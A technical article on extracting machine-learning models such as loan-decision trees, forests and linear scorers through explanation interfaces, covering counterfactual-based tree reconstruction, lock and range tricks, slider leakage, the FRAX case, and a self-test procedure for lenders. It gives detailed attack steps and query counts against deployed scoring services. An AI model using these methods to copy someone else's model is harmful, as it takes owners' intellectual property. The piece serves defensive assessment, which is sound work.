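The attacker needs a tool that accepts an input and a region, such as incomes from 3 to 6 and debts from 0 to 4. The tool must return the closest counterfactual inside that region or report that there isn't one. A recourse tool that lets users set permitted ranges takes requests of roughly this kind. The attack keeps a list of regions to explore, which at first contains only the whole input space, and works as follows:

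1. Take a region from the list and query its centre.
2. If the tool returns a counterfactual, cut the region at the new value of the feature that changed, and add the pieces to the list. If several features changed, cut along each of them.
3. If the tool reports that no counterfactual exists, give the whole region the decision at its centre and close it.
4. Repeat until the list is empty.

The paper's example has two features, x₁ and x₂, each ranging from 0 to 1. The attacker starts at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and the tool returns (0.5, 0.4). Only x₂ has changed, so she cuts the square along x₂ = 0.4. She then cuts the upper piece along x₁ = 0.7.

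Suppose the model has only these two thresholds and approves only inputs in the upper left block. The attacker then queries the centres of the three remaining pieces, finds no counterfactual in any of them, and closes them. She has used five queries, two to find the cuts and three to close the pieces.

Every possible input now lies in a closed region, so the attacker knows that her copy is functionally equivalent to the target. Someone who trains a surrogate can only estimate its fidelity on a sample. The attacker can also stop early and still have a working copy, because each cut assigns the query's decision to one side and the counterfactual's decision to the other. These assignments stand until later answers correct them.

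### How many queries the tree attack needs

The tool doesn't always reveal the cuts in a convenient order. If it had shown her the cut at x₁ = 0.7 first, she would have had to find the cut at x₂ = 0.4 on the left, and again on the right if the model also used it there. With the cut on both sides, she would have needed seven queries, three to find the cuts and four to close the pieces.

In general, s₁ thresholds on the first feature divide its range into s₁ + 1 intervals, and likewise for the others. With m features, the thresholds divide the input space into

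K = (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … × (sₘ + 1)

blocks. In the worst case, the attacker has to close every block separately. That takes K queries, plus at most K − 1 to make the cuts, because every cut adds at least one piece. The maximum is therefore 2K − 1.

The maximum number of queries depends on how the thresholds are distributed across features. Twenty thresholds on a single feature require at most 41 queries, ten on each of two features require at most 241, and two on each of ten features require at most 118,097. Someone who already knew the tree could confirm it with as few as 21 queries, one for each leaf, if each threshold appeared only once. The slides for *From Counterfactuals to Trees* give the ratio between the two counts as (2K − 1)/(n + 1) for n thresholds in total, and add that no attack that only divides regions can guarantee a better ratio.

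Real trees don't usually look like chessboards, and the attack finishes searching a large region of identical decisions in one query. The paper tested it on trees trained on Adult, COMPAS, two credit datasets and a set of student grades, with depths from 4 to 10 levels or no depth limit. It compared the attack with PathFinding, which Tramèr and colleagues used on BigML's trees. The counterfactual attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries to recover the same trees. The difference was smaller for large trees on Adult and the student data, which each had more than 40 features after the researchers converted categories into yes-or-no features.

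Much of that difference must come from the tool, because PathFinding has to search for each threshold, while a closest counterfactual contains it. With PathFinding's precision set to 0.00001, as in the experiment, a binary search on a feature that runs from 0 to 1 takes 17 answers per threshold. PathFinding also needs a way to identify the leaf, which a random forest doesn't offer, so it could not be used on the paper's forests.

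For forests, the paper compared the attack with surrogates trained on counterfactuals from the methods of Aïvodji and colleagues and DualCF. All the forests were trained on COMPAS, and the query counts are averages:

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

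The trained surrogates each used 3,000 queries and reached 98% to 100% fidelity, but with no guarantee of fidelity. The exact attack used at most about a twentieth as many queries. Its query count grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so a forest with twice as many nodes needed about 30% more queries. The paper attributes this slow growth to redundancy in large forests, which repeat many of the same splits and can be matched decision for decision by a much smaller tree.

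COMPAS makes such redundancy especially likely because the version used here has only five features, three of them binary. Those three can divide people into only eight groups, however many trees the forest contains, and the remaining thresholds must all fall on the other two features. A lender's forest with 30 continuous features could have far more distinct blocks. The table is good evidence that having more trees does not protect a model, but it gives little indication of how well the attack would work with many features.

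### When the advice is only approximate

The tree attack got its answers from OCEAN, a program that uses mathematical optimization to find the closest counterfactual and can establish that none exists. In most of the experiments in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, surrogates trained on DiCE's answers had higher fidelity than those trained on OCEAN's with the same number of queries, even though DiCE only searches heuristically.

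The paper suggests that DiCE's answers are more varied and don't all lie next to the boundary. Boundary shift may be part of the reason. In the earlier example, a query at an income of 1 and an exact counterfactual at 5 placed the surrogate's boundary at 3. If the tool overshot and returned 8, the midpoint would be 4.5, much closer to the true boundary at 5. For a query at 4, the same answer would give a midpoint of 6, which is too high, but over many queries such errors fall on both sides and partly cancel.

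On COMPAS, however, the two kinds of counterfactual gave similar results, and OCEAN's sometimes did better. After 3,000 queries against the COMPAS forests, DualCF reached 98% to 99% fidelity on test data with DiCE's answers and 100%, after rounding, with OCEAN's. Aïvodji and colleagues also found that asking DiCE for closer counterfactuals tended to help the attacker, at least when they asked for several varied ones at once. So closeness seems to hurt the attacker only when her training method treats a point on the boundary like any other.

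Exact reconstruction depends much more on the quality of the answers. Suppose the tool in the two-feature example had returned (0.5, 0.3) instead of (0.5, 0.4). The attacker can still correct a cut at 0.3, because the piece above it contains both decisions and stays on the list. But later answers might lead to cuts at 0.35 and then 0.38, which approach 0.4 without ever reaching it. If the service also answers label queries, the attacker can avoid this with a binary search between 0.3 and 0.5, which finds the threshold to within 0.001 in eight answers.

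Missing a counterfactual altogether does more harm to the attack. If the tool's search fails and it reports that none exists, the attacker closes a region that contains both decisions. Part of her copy is then wrong, and she has no warning. She could query a few random points in the region, but they might all miss a small pocket with the other decision, so she can no longer prove that her copy is functionally equivalent. According to the slides for *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, the attack also works with non-optimal counterfactuals. That is plausible for a copy with high fidelity, but a guaranteed exact copy still needs a tool that is right whenever it reports that no counterfactual exists.

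Giving approximate advice therefore offers some protection against an exact copy of the model, but perhaps none against a good but inexact one. It also harms honest users, who change more than they need to if they follow a counterfactual beyond the boundary. A lender that made its advice less accurate as a defence could end up telling applicants to earn an extra $30,000 they don't need, while making its model easier to copy by training.

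In the paper's experiments, a surrogate tree copied a target tree with higher fidelity than a neural network did, and a surrogate forest did the same for a target forest. Knowing the target's exact settings, such as its maximum depth, didn't help further and sometimes slowed the attack. Knowing that a lender uses trees would therefore help an attacker, but a lender that has already disclosed this adds little risk by publishing the settings too.

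### How far the numbers apply to a live service

The experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues, by Wang and colleagues and in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* all targeted models that the researchers had trained themselves, using counterfactual programs that they also ran. The researchers didn't have to open an account, pay for queries, wait between requests or avoid a fraud team. Tramèr and colleagues did send their queries to commercial services, but the models they attacked were in their own accounts.

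The datasets are also small and familiar. The largest covers fewer than 50,000 people, and the smallest covers the grades of 395 students. Adult and COMPAS appear in two of the three papers. The neural networks had at most a few layers, and the decisions were all yes or no. A bank may train its model on millions of records and hundreds of features. The number of records matters less than the number of features, because the attacker only has to copy the boundary, and more features generally allow a more complicated boundary.

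Most of the attackers also had convenient data. In Wang and his co-authors' experiments, the queries came from the same dataset as the target's training records, and Aïvodji and colleagues gave their best-informed attacker the same advantage. A competitor's customers might be richer, younger or from a different region than the target's, and a surrogate trained on them would be least reliable for applicants unlike them. The figures for an attacker who knew only the marginals, though from a single dataset, are probably a better guide here than those for an attacker with real records.

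These conditions mostly favour the attacker, so extracting a model from a live service might take more queries than the papers report. But the reported counts aren't a safe minimum either, because DualCF and the method of Aïvodji and colleagues choose their starting points without looking at earlier answers, and a patient attacker could choose better ones. The tree attack adapts to earlier answers, and it copied forests exactly with fewer than 150 queries on average, few enough for one person to enter by hand in an afternoon.

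The tools in these experiments also accepted an unusually wide range of requests. DiCE generated counterfactuals for approved applicants as well as refused ones, and for people who could not exist. OCEAN accepted any region the attacker chose and searched all of it. Whether an attacker can use these methods on a particular website depends on which of these requests its form accepts.

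## Checking which attacks an interactive interface makes possible

If a website accepts the same requests as the system attacked in a published experiment and returns the same answers, the attacker gets the same copy of the model, whether she writes a script or moves a slider. Checking whether an interactive tool makes an attack possible therefore requires comparing the requests it accepts and the answers it returns with those the attack needs.

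### From controls to queries

The owner of an interface can do most of this with a list of its controls:

1. List everything a user can change, including locks, permitted ranges and follow-up questions.
2. Write down everything the page shows in response. Colours, progress bars and messages such as "no option found" all count as answers.
3. Note which inputs the user can set freely and which come from a record that the service has verified.
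4. Match each control to a query type, and count how many answers one action can release.
5. Check whether the answers come from the deployed model, from a simplified version of it, or from a language model's own guess.

| Control | Query it answers | What one action can release |
|---|---|---|
| Form with a submit button | Label or score | One answer |
| Live slider | Label or score | One answer for each position the slider passes |
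| Slider coloured by outcome | Label or score | Answers for every position, before the user moves anything |
| "What should I change?" | Counterfactual | One point on or beyond the boundary |
| "Show me another option" | Counterfactual | Another point from the same starting input |
| The same buttons with locks or ranges | Restricted counterfactual | One point inside a region the user chose |
| "No option found" | Label for a whole region | One decision for every input in the region, if the search was exhaustive |
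| "Which factors mattered?" | Feature attribution | One number per feature |
| Typed question | Any of these | Depends on the operation the system runs |

The lender's income slider has 2,001 positions, from $0 to $200,000 in steps of $100. If the decision updates as the slider moves, an applicant who drags it slowly from one end to the other sees the decision at every position, including the change at $50,000. A binary search would find that change with only eleven answers, so nearly all the answers from the drag are unnecessary. But a log that counts gestures or page visits would record the whole drag as a single action.

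Some live sliders respond quickly because the page downloads the model and runs it in the applicant's browser. The applicant can then read the weights in the page's code, so a query limit does not protect the model.

A slider can reveal the model's scores even before anyone moves it. Beretta (2026) presents Feature Space Navigator in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*. The tool colours each slider according to the model's score at every value, which shows where changing that feature alone would reverse the decision. It doesn't restrict users to plausible changes, because Beretta wants them to judge plausibility for themselves. It also doesn't store what users do, which protects their privacy but leaves the owner without a record of who asked what.

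Checking a dialogue interface requires looking at what the system does with each question. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) presents a tool for models of energy consumption that builds on TalkToModel, the chat system that turns questions into commands. The tool handles feature importance, counterfactuals and what-if questions, so users can enter most of the queries in the table through a single text box.

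### What a lock gives away

Suppose the lender's recourse tool minimizes the sum of absolute changes. The applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 asks what she should change, and the tool suggests (5, 4). She then locks her income and asks again. Now the tool can change only her debt, and it suggests (3, 0).

Both points lie on the boundary. From (3, 0) to (5, 4), income rises by 2 and debt by 4, so each unit of income makes up for two units of debt. The line through the points is 2 × income − debt = 6, so she has learned the lender's whole rule from two answers.

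The lock lets her get a second point on the line without entering someone else's figures. Both questions are about her own application, so a lender that checked her income and debt against official documents would find nothing wrong.

The same trick works with more features. Suppose she locks every feature except one, asks for advice, and repeats this for each feature in turn. If her score is g below the cut-off and feature i has weight wᵢ, the tool has to change that feature by

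δᵢ = g / wᵢ,

so the weights are in proportion to 1/δᵢ. In the lender's case, the changes are +2 for income and −4 for debt. Their reciprocals are 1/2 and −1/4, which gives weights in the ratio 2 to −1. With 20 features, she needs 20 answers, all about one person. Coloured sliders would show her the same 20 changes on one screen, as precisely as she could read the colours.

This calculation requires a linear model, exact answers, and features that can each reverse the decision alone. The last condition often fails. An applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 4 scores 0, and clearing her debt would raise her score only to 4, which is still too low. If she locks her income, the tool finds no option. She can instead allow an income of up to 4, and the tool then suggests raising it to 4 and cutting her debt to 2. Without restrictions, it suggests (5, 4), so she again has two points on the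 decision boundary.

A "no option found" answer can also reveal a lot. Suppose the first applicant restricts the search to incomes up to 4 and debts of at least 3. The best application in that region, (4, 3), scores 5, so the tool finds no option. If both figures on the form run from 0 to 10, this one answer reveals the model's decision for 28% of all possible inputs.

For this lender, a label query could have revealed the same information. Anyone who assumes that more income and less debt never hurt an application could submit (4, 3), see the refusal, and conclude that the lender refuses all the weaker applications in the region. Many trees and neural networks don't follow this pattern. With those models, an attacker learns much more from a message that covers a whole region than from any single label, and the tree reconstruction attack depends on such messages.

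A lender can prevent some of this by refusing to recommend changes to certain features, such as age. If 5 of the 20 features are off limits, the applicant can still use locks to find the weights of the other 15, but she learns only the combined effect of the 5 fixed features at her own values. She can find their separate weights with one answer from each of five other people whose fixed features differ in suitable ways, for a total of 20 answers from six people.

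Oksuz and colleagues recommend that a threat model name the caller, the person whose data the query concerns, and the adversary, because these can be three different people. Tying queries to verified records ensures that each query concerns a real applicant, but a loan broker could still make queries for hundreds of applicants.

### What existing tools accept

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes Glass-Box, a system that explains loan decisions in voice or chat conversations. The table compares Glass-Box with tools that people use for similar questions.

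| Tool | What it returns | Model behind it | Intended users | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-Box | Decisions, and counterfactuals with chosen features included or excluded | Decision tree trained on German credit data | Visitors to demonstrations | Free, starting from one of ten fictional people |
| What-If Tool | Predictions after an edit, and the nearest record with another prediction | Any model the user connects | Machine-learning practitioners | Free |
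| DiCE | Several counterfactuals, with optional limits on features and ranges | Any classifier the user connects | Programmers | Free |
| GAM Coach | Plans within the user's limits | Generalized additive model | Rejected loan applicants | The applicant's details, with limits she sets |
| Credit-score simulators | A projected score after a change | Usually an estimate of one particular score | Consumers | Typically the user's own credit file plus preset changes |
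| Surgical risk calculator | Estimated risks | Statistical model trained on past operations | Surgeons, together with patients | Free |

Glass-Box accepts the widest range of questions from the public. Its users pick a fictional person and can change the details, for example by telling the system they are 27, not 45. "What if?" is a label query. "Why?" returns the shortest counterfactual, "Why despite?" excludes the features the user names, and "Why given?" requires them. Asking again returns longer and longer counterfactuals until Glass-Box reports that none are left. Users can also ask "What if?" about a counterfactual they have just received, which lets them explore both sides of the boundary.

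Users can also query the model by asking about fairness. When someone asks whether a decision is fair, Glass-Box searches for a counterfactual that depends on a protected attribute, such as gender. If it finds one, the user learns that the tree uses that attribute and sees a change that would reverse the decision.

Sokol and Flach warn that an attacker could rebuild the tree from enough of Glass-Box's counterfactuals, because each one reveals at least one of the tree's thresholds. For example, if someone learns from Glass-Box that being older than 25 would have changed the decision, the tree must contain a split at age 25. The warning follows from how Glass-Box computes its answers. Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback from 6 experts and 11 festival visitors, but did not report an attempt to copy the tree.

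Their advice on good explanations would sometimes make copying easier. They want an explanation to state how far it applies, for instance to everyone whose value on one feature lies between 0.4 and 1.7 and whose other details are the same. This would help honest users, who tended to assume that an answer about one person also held for similar people. But it would also give an attacker both ends of an interval in which the decision stays the same. Finding them on a slider with 2,000 steps would otherwise take 22 labels.

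The What-If Tool and DiCE were not designed for outsiders. According to *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), connecting the What-If Tool to a model takes programming skills. Users can also supply their own prediction function, so an attacker could connect the tool to someone else's prediction service and use it to plan queries. The nearest counterfactual the What-If Tool shows is an existing record from the loaded dataset. That record may lie well beyond the decision boundary, but showing it to a stranger could still expose a real person's data.

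DiCE lets a programmer choose which features may vary and within what ranges. A company that put these settings on a public page would offer users restricted counterfactuals. However, DiCE's heuristic search can't guarantee that the model makes the same decision throughout a region.

GAM Coach gives stronger guarantees because it uses integer linear programming, an optimization method that can prove that no plan satisfies the user's limits. Its models are generalized additive models, which are fairly simple. They compute a separate contribution from each feature and add them up, and each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. If a page showed exact scores from such a model, an attacker could trace each curve by varying one feature at a time and holding the others fixed. For 20 features with 50 steps each and no interactions between them, this would take 20 × 49 + 1 =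 981 scores.

*ReasonX* (2026) gives users more control by letting them add and retract constraints and choose how the tool measures distance. An attacker therefore doesn't have to guess the distance rule. ReasonX's answers are linear constraints, so one answer can describe an entire edge of a region. The user can then include part of that answer in her next question.

Credit-score simulators usually allow much less. A typical one starts from the customer's own credit file and offers a short list of changes, such as paying off a card or missing a payment. Each change she tries is a score query, but she can't choose her starting point. A lender may also use a different score or add its own rules, so even an exact copy of the simulator could differ from the model that decides on her loan.

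Public medical calculators are more open. The American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* describes a web form with 20 patient characteristics and a model trained on more than 4.3 million operations. A logistic regression with 20 numerical features can be copied from 21 exact probabilities. Copying this model would probably take more, since one of the inputs is the type of surgery and each type may need its own weight. But the form doesn't check that a patient is real, so an attacker could enter as many invented patients as she liked.

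### The objection that few services offer restricted counterfactuals

The tree reconstruction attack needs restricted counterfactuals, and *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that deployed explanation services rarely offer them. It cites no survey of such services, but the tools in the table are consistent with its claim. Glass-Box and GAM Coach are research systems and DiCE is a software library, so none of them is a case of a bank offering restricted counterfactuals to the public.

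The objection should not much reassure someone about to release a recourse tool. Locks and ranges make advice useful to a person who can't raise her income or won't sell her car, but a service that adds them also lets an attacker make the kind of request the attack needs, whatever other services offer.

A service that leaves out ranges may still disclose more than it intends, because an exact closest counterfactual also shows that no closer one exists. If the closest approved application to (3, 4) requires a total change of 2, the lender must refuse every application that differs from (3, 4) by less than that. This includes all applications with incomes from 2.1 to 3.9 and debts from 3.1 to 4.9. By asking about many different inputs, an attacker can cover most of the input space with such regions. The regions shrink near the boundary, so she needs more queries than with ranges and may never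 close the last gaps. Her copy of the model could still be very good, but she couldn't prove that it was exact.

Some attacks don't need counterfactuals. The attack that Magara and colleagues propose uses only predictions, and part of it searches between pairs of inputs with opposite decisions. An attacker can make the necessary queries through any form that lets users enter arbitrary values and shows probabilities.

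### Where an interface falls short of an attack's assumptions

Interactive tools are well suited to attacks in some ways. An attacker can choose each question based on the last answer, and the tools are partly meant for finding the decision boundary, which *Model Science* (2025) lists as a benefit of what-if interfaces. But there are several reasons to doubt that an attack would work as well on a website as it did in a laboratory.

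People query an interface slowly. At ten seconds per answer, copying the 20-feature linear model from 220 labels would take 37 minutes. The 1,000 counterfactual queries in the largest experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues would take more than eight hours at 30 seconds each, which is tedious but feasible for one person. A script could do it much faster, because a web page usually sends its requests to a server, and a program can send the same requests. Human pace therefore protects a model only if the service enforces it. The American College of Surgeons does something like this when its surgical risk calculator interrupts visitors and asks them to tick a checkbox before they continue. The college's terms of use, set out in *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, also forbid other platforms to integrate the calculator, which may deter companies but doesn't block queries.

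Limiting the range of values a form accepts also gives little protection if few applicants fall outside that range. If the income field stops at $200,000, an attacker can't find out how the model treats higher incomes, but her copy's fidelity on typical applicants will barely drop if hardly any of them earn that much. Coarse inputs protect the model better. If the simulator offered income bands of $10,000 while the real application asked for an exact figure, her copy would be unreliable for anyone whose band contains the boundary.

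Approximate advice protects a model only if the other controls on the page are equally vague. Suppose the lender rounds its advice up generously and tells the first applicant to earn $55,000. If the page also has the income slider, she knows the change lies between $30,000 and $55,000. That leaves 250 steps, and she can find the right one with eight labels. Starting from her own income without any advice, she would have needed eleven. The slider lets her find the boundary despite the rounding, and the advice saves her only three labels. On a page without a slider or an editable form, the same rounding would hide the boundary much better, so the owner has to judge the controls together.

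The strongest reason for doubt is that an interface may not run the real model. Glass-Box takes its explanations directly from the tree that makes the decisions, so its thresholds are exact. Other tools explain a simpler model that approximates the real one, and Sokol and Flach expect these tools to leak less.

How closely a copy of the simulator matches the lender's model depends on how well the simulator approximates that model. Suppose the simulator agrees with the lender on 95% of applicants, and an attacker's copy agrees with the simulator on 98%. The copy then agrees with the lender on between 93% and 97%, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap. A simulator accurate enough for applicants to rely on is therefore accurate enough to be worth copying. A much less accurate one would protect the model better, but it would mislead the applicants it was built to help.

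### A scoring system copied through its public form

The best-documented case of someone copying a deployed scoring system through its website involves FRAX, an online calculator that estimates a person's risk of breaking a bone within ten years. *An overview of the use of the fracture risk assessment tool (FRAX)* lists the calculator's inputs as seven yes-or-no risk factors, such as smoking and a parent's hip fracture, along with age, sex, body mass index and, optionally, bone density. Anyone can use the form, but the algorithm is not public.

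For *Reverse Engineering the FRAX Algorithm* (2022), Allbritton-King, Elrod and colleagues collected hip fracture scores from the website for 473,088 different inputs, all describing white women with moderately low bone density. Seven yes-or-no questions have 128 possible sets of answers, and 473,088 is exactly 128 × 3,696, so the researchers may have tested every set of answers with the same 3,696 combinations of the other inputs. Entering the inputs by hand at ten seconds each would have taken 55 days without a break, so they almost certainly automated the process.

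They then fitted a generalized linear model to the scores, with an R² of 0.91. Age and bone density had the largest effects, while body mass index hardly mattered. The scores also showed that 98% of the input combinations for women aged 65 or over with a previous fracture exceeded the threshold for recommending treatment.

An R² of 0.91 measures how closely the fitted model follows the scores, not how often the two would lead to different treatment decisions, so it isn't a fidelity of 91%. The researchers didn't need the fitted model for combinations they had entered, because they could look up the original scores. Their copy covers only one group of women and one of the calculator's two predictions.

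They also used far more queries than an attacker would probably need if she chose them carefully. The review article *FRAX* puts the website's traffic at about 3 million visits a year, so they collected as many scores as the site gets visits in nearly two months. A service that monitored its traffic would have a good chance of noticing that many queries, but would be much more likely to miss a few hundred.

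The FRAX case shows that score queries through a public form can yield a useful approximation of a working system. The researchers wanted clinical insight, but a competitor could have used the same method. The researchers didn't test counterfactuals, locks or dialogue, and no published experiment appears to have extracted a model through those controls. The review by Oksuz and colleagues, which includes 13 extraction studies and covers work up to August 2026, classifies attacks by how the attacker obtains an explanation but doesn't distinguish a programming interface from a page with sliders.

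The case that an attack transfers to interactive interfaces is therefore strongest where a mathematical proof can replace an experiment. For a linear model, exact advice with locks determines the boundary, whoever sets the locks. For a tree or forest, the reconstruction attack works through any interface that accepts free inputs and ranges and gives exact answers. Glass-Box and GAM Coach accept similar requests, so it is reasonable to infer that an attacker could copy the models behind them, but nobody has published an attempt.

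Much less is known about a service that gives approximate advice on a complicated model and only answers questions about verified applicants. The closest evidence is the 1,000-query attack in which Aïvodji and colleagues started from real census records. Repeating that attack on a service with verified records would take up to 1,000 cooperating applicants. A few applicants might be enough if they used locks and ranges many times, but no experiment has tested how many applicants it would take.

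## Running a test extraction before release

The owner of an interactive service can attack its own model before release and measure the result better than an outsider could. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that copying someone else's live model, even for research, may damage the owner's intellectual property, and that outsiders often can't tell how well their copy does the original task. A lender that attacks its own model can compare the copy with the original on as many inputs as it likes.

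### Setting up the test

The lender should attack a private copy of the whole service, with the same forms, rounding and input checks that applicants will meet. An attack on the bare model could rely on requests that the form would reject. The test has six steps:

1. Name what needs protecting and set a limit in advance, such as "nobody with 1,000 requests should reach 95% fidelity on our applicants".
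2. Write down what the attacker knows about the model, what data she has and how many requests she can make.
3. Train a copy on her own data, without sending any requests.
4. Attack with the decisions or scores alone.
5. Add one kind of explanation and repeat the attack, then do the same for each other kind separately.
6. Attack with everything the page shows.

If the lender plans to limit queries or blur its answers, it should run the test again with those defences on.

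Researchers often skip the second step. Oliynyk and her co-authors reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few defined the attacker explicitly. Some defined one attacker and then tested another. The attacker's data needs the most care to specify. The attacker might have records from the same population as the target's training data, records of the same kind from a different population, unrelated records, or none at all. In the lender's case, the attacker could use records of the lender's past applicants, records of a competitor's customers, or invented applicants.

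*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which access to data like the target's training data mattered more to an attacker's success than how she chose her queries. If the lender gave one attack 500 real applicants and another 50, the difference in results might therefore be due more to the data than to the explanations.

The copy trained without requests shows how much the attacker could do without the lender's interface. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) presents an attack that uses explanations to choose its queries, and it includes such a baseline. On a breast cancer dataset, a few real records from each class could be enough to train a reasonably accurate copy with no queries.

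The last step matters because two kinds of answer can reveal more together than separately. Suppose the lender's page shows a score but no decision, and the recourse tool shows an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 that she would be approved at (5, 4). Three scores reveal the formula, 2 × income − debt, but not the cut-off. The recourse answer gives one point on the boundary but not its slope. With both, she can put (5, 4) into the formula to find the cut-off, 6, and draw the whole boundary.

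### Measuring what an explanation adds

In their review of attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz and colleagues define marginal leakage as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

Here M is a measure of success, such as fidelity, and A is the attack. The attacker receives predictions o and explanations e, already has the knowledge and data K, and can make Q requests. The first term is the attacker's success with predictions and explanations, and the second is her success with predictions alone, with everything else unchanged.

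Suppose an attacker with 1,000 requests uses the lender's counterfactuals and reaches 96% fidelity. To tell how much the counterfactuals contributed, the lender has to run the same attack with decisions alone. If that attack reaches 95%, the counterfactuals added one point, and removing them would deprive applicants of useful advice while barely protecting the model. If it reaches 80%, the counterfactuals added 16 points.

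The lender can also set a target fidelity and count how many fewer requests the attacker needs to reach it with explanations than without. Explanations that don't raise fidelity after 1,000 requests may still let the attacker reach the same fidelity after 100, which matters if the service limits each account to 200.

Many published attacks change several things at once, so they don't isolate the explanation's contribution. Oksuz and his co-authors give the example of an attack to infer whose records were in the training data. It combined explanations with a new way of querying the model, and a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks. They consider a different experiment cleaner. In it, the attacker trained copies of image classifiers with and without explanations, and the explanations raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits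 and up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

A poor baseline makes any explanation look dangerous, as the label-only copies in the experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues may have done for counterfactuals.

The formula compares the same attack with and without explanations, so it measures how much explanations help that attack. But a real attacker who loses access to explanations can switch to a different attack. To see what it would gain by removing explanations, the lender should therefore also compare the best attack it can find with them to the best it can find without them.

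### What to record

The lender should record fidelity at several points, for example after 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 requests, because an attack that is behind at 100 may be ahead at 1,000. It should measure fidelity twice at each point, once on typical applicants and once on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the form accepts. It also helps to record the fidelity of a baseline that always gives the most common decision, since any real copy ought to beat it.

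The test needs to count both the attacker's requests to the service and the number of times the service runs its model. These differ because LIME explains one prediction by running the model on many slightly altered versions of the input. If it uses 1,000 versions, one request from the attacker leads to about 1,000 model runs. The first count shows how many requests the attack takes while the service explains its decisions. The second gives a rough estimate of how many requests the attacker would need to produce the same explanations herself.

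Oliynyk and her co-authors also recommend counting any answers the attacker collects only to check her copy. Otherwise an attack reported as using 1,000 answers might have used 1,500. In AUTOLYCUS, the attacker can avoid collecting extra answers by setting aside some she already has for this check.

The test record should also include the target model's accuracy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked three image classifiers using only labels and found that the copies reproduced a target's correct predictions much better than its mistakes. A more accurate target was therefore easier to copy with high fidelity. If the lender improves its model and the next test shows higher fidelity, the cause may be the better model rather than a change to the page.

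### What AUTOLYCUS and CUTPURSE found

AUTOLYCUS starts with a few real inputs and requests a prediction and an explanation for each. It then picks the three features each explanation ranks highest, changes their values to make new inputs, and queries those in turn. When it reaches its query limit, it trains a copy of the model on all the answers.

How far the attack moves each feature depends on the explanation method. LIME sorts a continuous feature into bins and reports which bin the input falls into, so the attack can move the feature just past the edge of that bin. In an example where a model predicts a suitable crop from soil and weather, the attack changes a humidity of 91.71 to 88.49 because LIME reported an edge at 88.50. SHAP gives no edges, so the attack moves the feature by a preset step.

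With 1,000 queries, AUTOLYCUS reached 93.7% fidelity in copying a decision tree trained on the Adult census data. The older path-finding attack needed 18,323 queries, but it produced an exact copy and used no explanations. The two attacks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much the explanations helped.

Magara and colleagues tested the components of AUTOLYCUS separately on six datasets, covering crops, income, breast cancer, nursery-school applications, mushrooms and handwritten digits. On each, they attacked five kinds of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. The budget was 100 queries for breast cancer and 1,000 for the other datasets. For each of the 30 combinations of dataset and model, they divided the data in ten different ways and retrained the target each time.

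They first replaced the explanation's ranking with a random choice of features. On average, the ranking made no difference. Copies made with SHAP's ranking were 0.2 percentage points less faithful than those made with random features, and copies made with LIME's were 0.6 points less faithful, both well within the margin of error. Individual results varied widely, though. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 for logistic regression.

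LIME's bin edges did help, adding 6.7 points on average and 41 for logistic regression on the crop data. A lender that stopped the test here would conclude that the edges leak a lot about its model.

But LIME's default edges are the quartiles of a background dataset, which divide its values into four equally large groups and don't depend on the model. An attacker with similar data can compute her own quartiles. Magara and her co-authors tested this on the 12 combinations where the service's edges had helped most reliably, and the gains were almost the same, with the attacker's own edges doing 0.7 points better on average. For logistic regression on the crop data, one record of each crop was enough to match the service's edges.

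| Attack | What the service explains | Mean fidelity, all 30 combinations | Fidelity, logistic regression on crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | Nothing | 68.8% | 38.9% |
| AUTOLYCUS without edges | Ranking | 69.6% | 39.5% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Ranking and edges | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Random features, attacker's own edges | Nothing | 76.8% | 82.3% |
| CUTPURSE | Nothing | 80.1% | 91.6% |

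The marginal leakage depends on which row is the baseline. AUTOLYCUS's explanations seem to add 7.5 points on average over the first row, but nothing over the fourth, where the attacker makes better use of her own data. The fourth row is the fairer baseline if real attackers are likely to have such data. If they aren't, the service's edges help them more. When the attacker had records for only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, using the service's edges scored 5.4 points higher than using her own.

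CUTPURSE uses the attacker's own edges, mixes values from her records to create more varied inputs, and runs binary searches between inputs with different predictions. Without requesting any explanations, it beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.9 points on the four datasets with continuous features, but it did 2.5 points worse on the two datasets with only categories. Categories such as mushroom colours have no natural order, so their quartiles are meaningless.

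Magara and her co-authors stress that this improvement comes from a stronger attack, not from additional disclosure. Their attacker also had the advantages of receiving probabilities, knowing what kind of model she was copying and starting with real records from the same population. Their results don't cover neural networks or other explanation methods.

CUTPURSE also shows why the lender needs several points on the curve. With 100 queries, it can do worse than AUTOLYCUS because it spends up to 55 of them on varied inputs and boundary searches. In the examples Magara and her co-authors describe, it catches up by 250 queries.

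### Why this doesn't clear counterfactuals

Suppose the quartiles of income among the lender's applicants are 3, 5 and 8. If the lender raises its cut-off from 6 to 7, LIME's bin edges stay at 3, 5 and 8 because the applicants haven't changed. But the counterfactual for the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 moves from (5, 4) to (5.5, 4). The attacker can't work out that change from her own data, however much she has.

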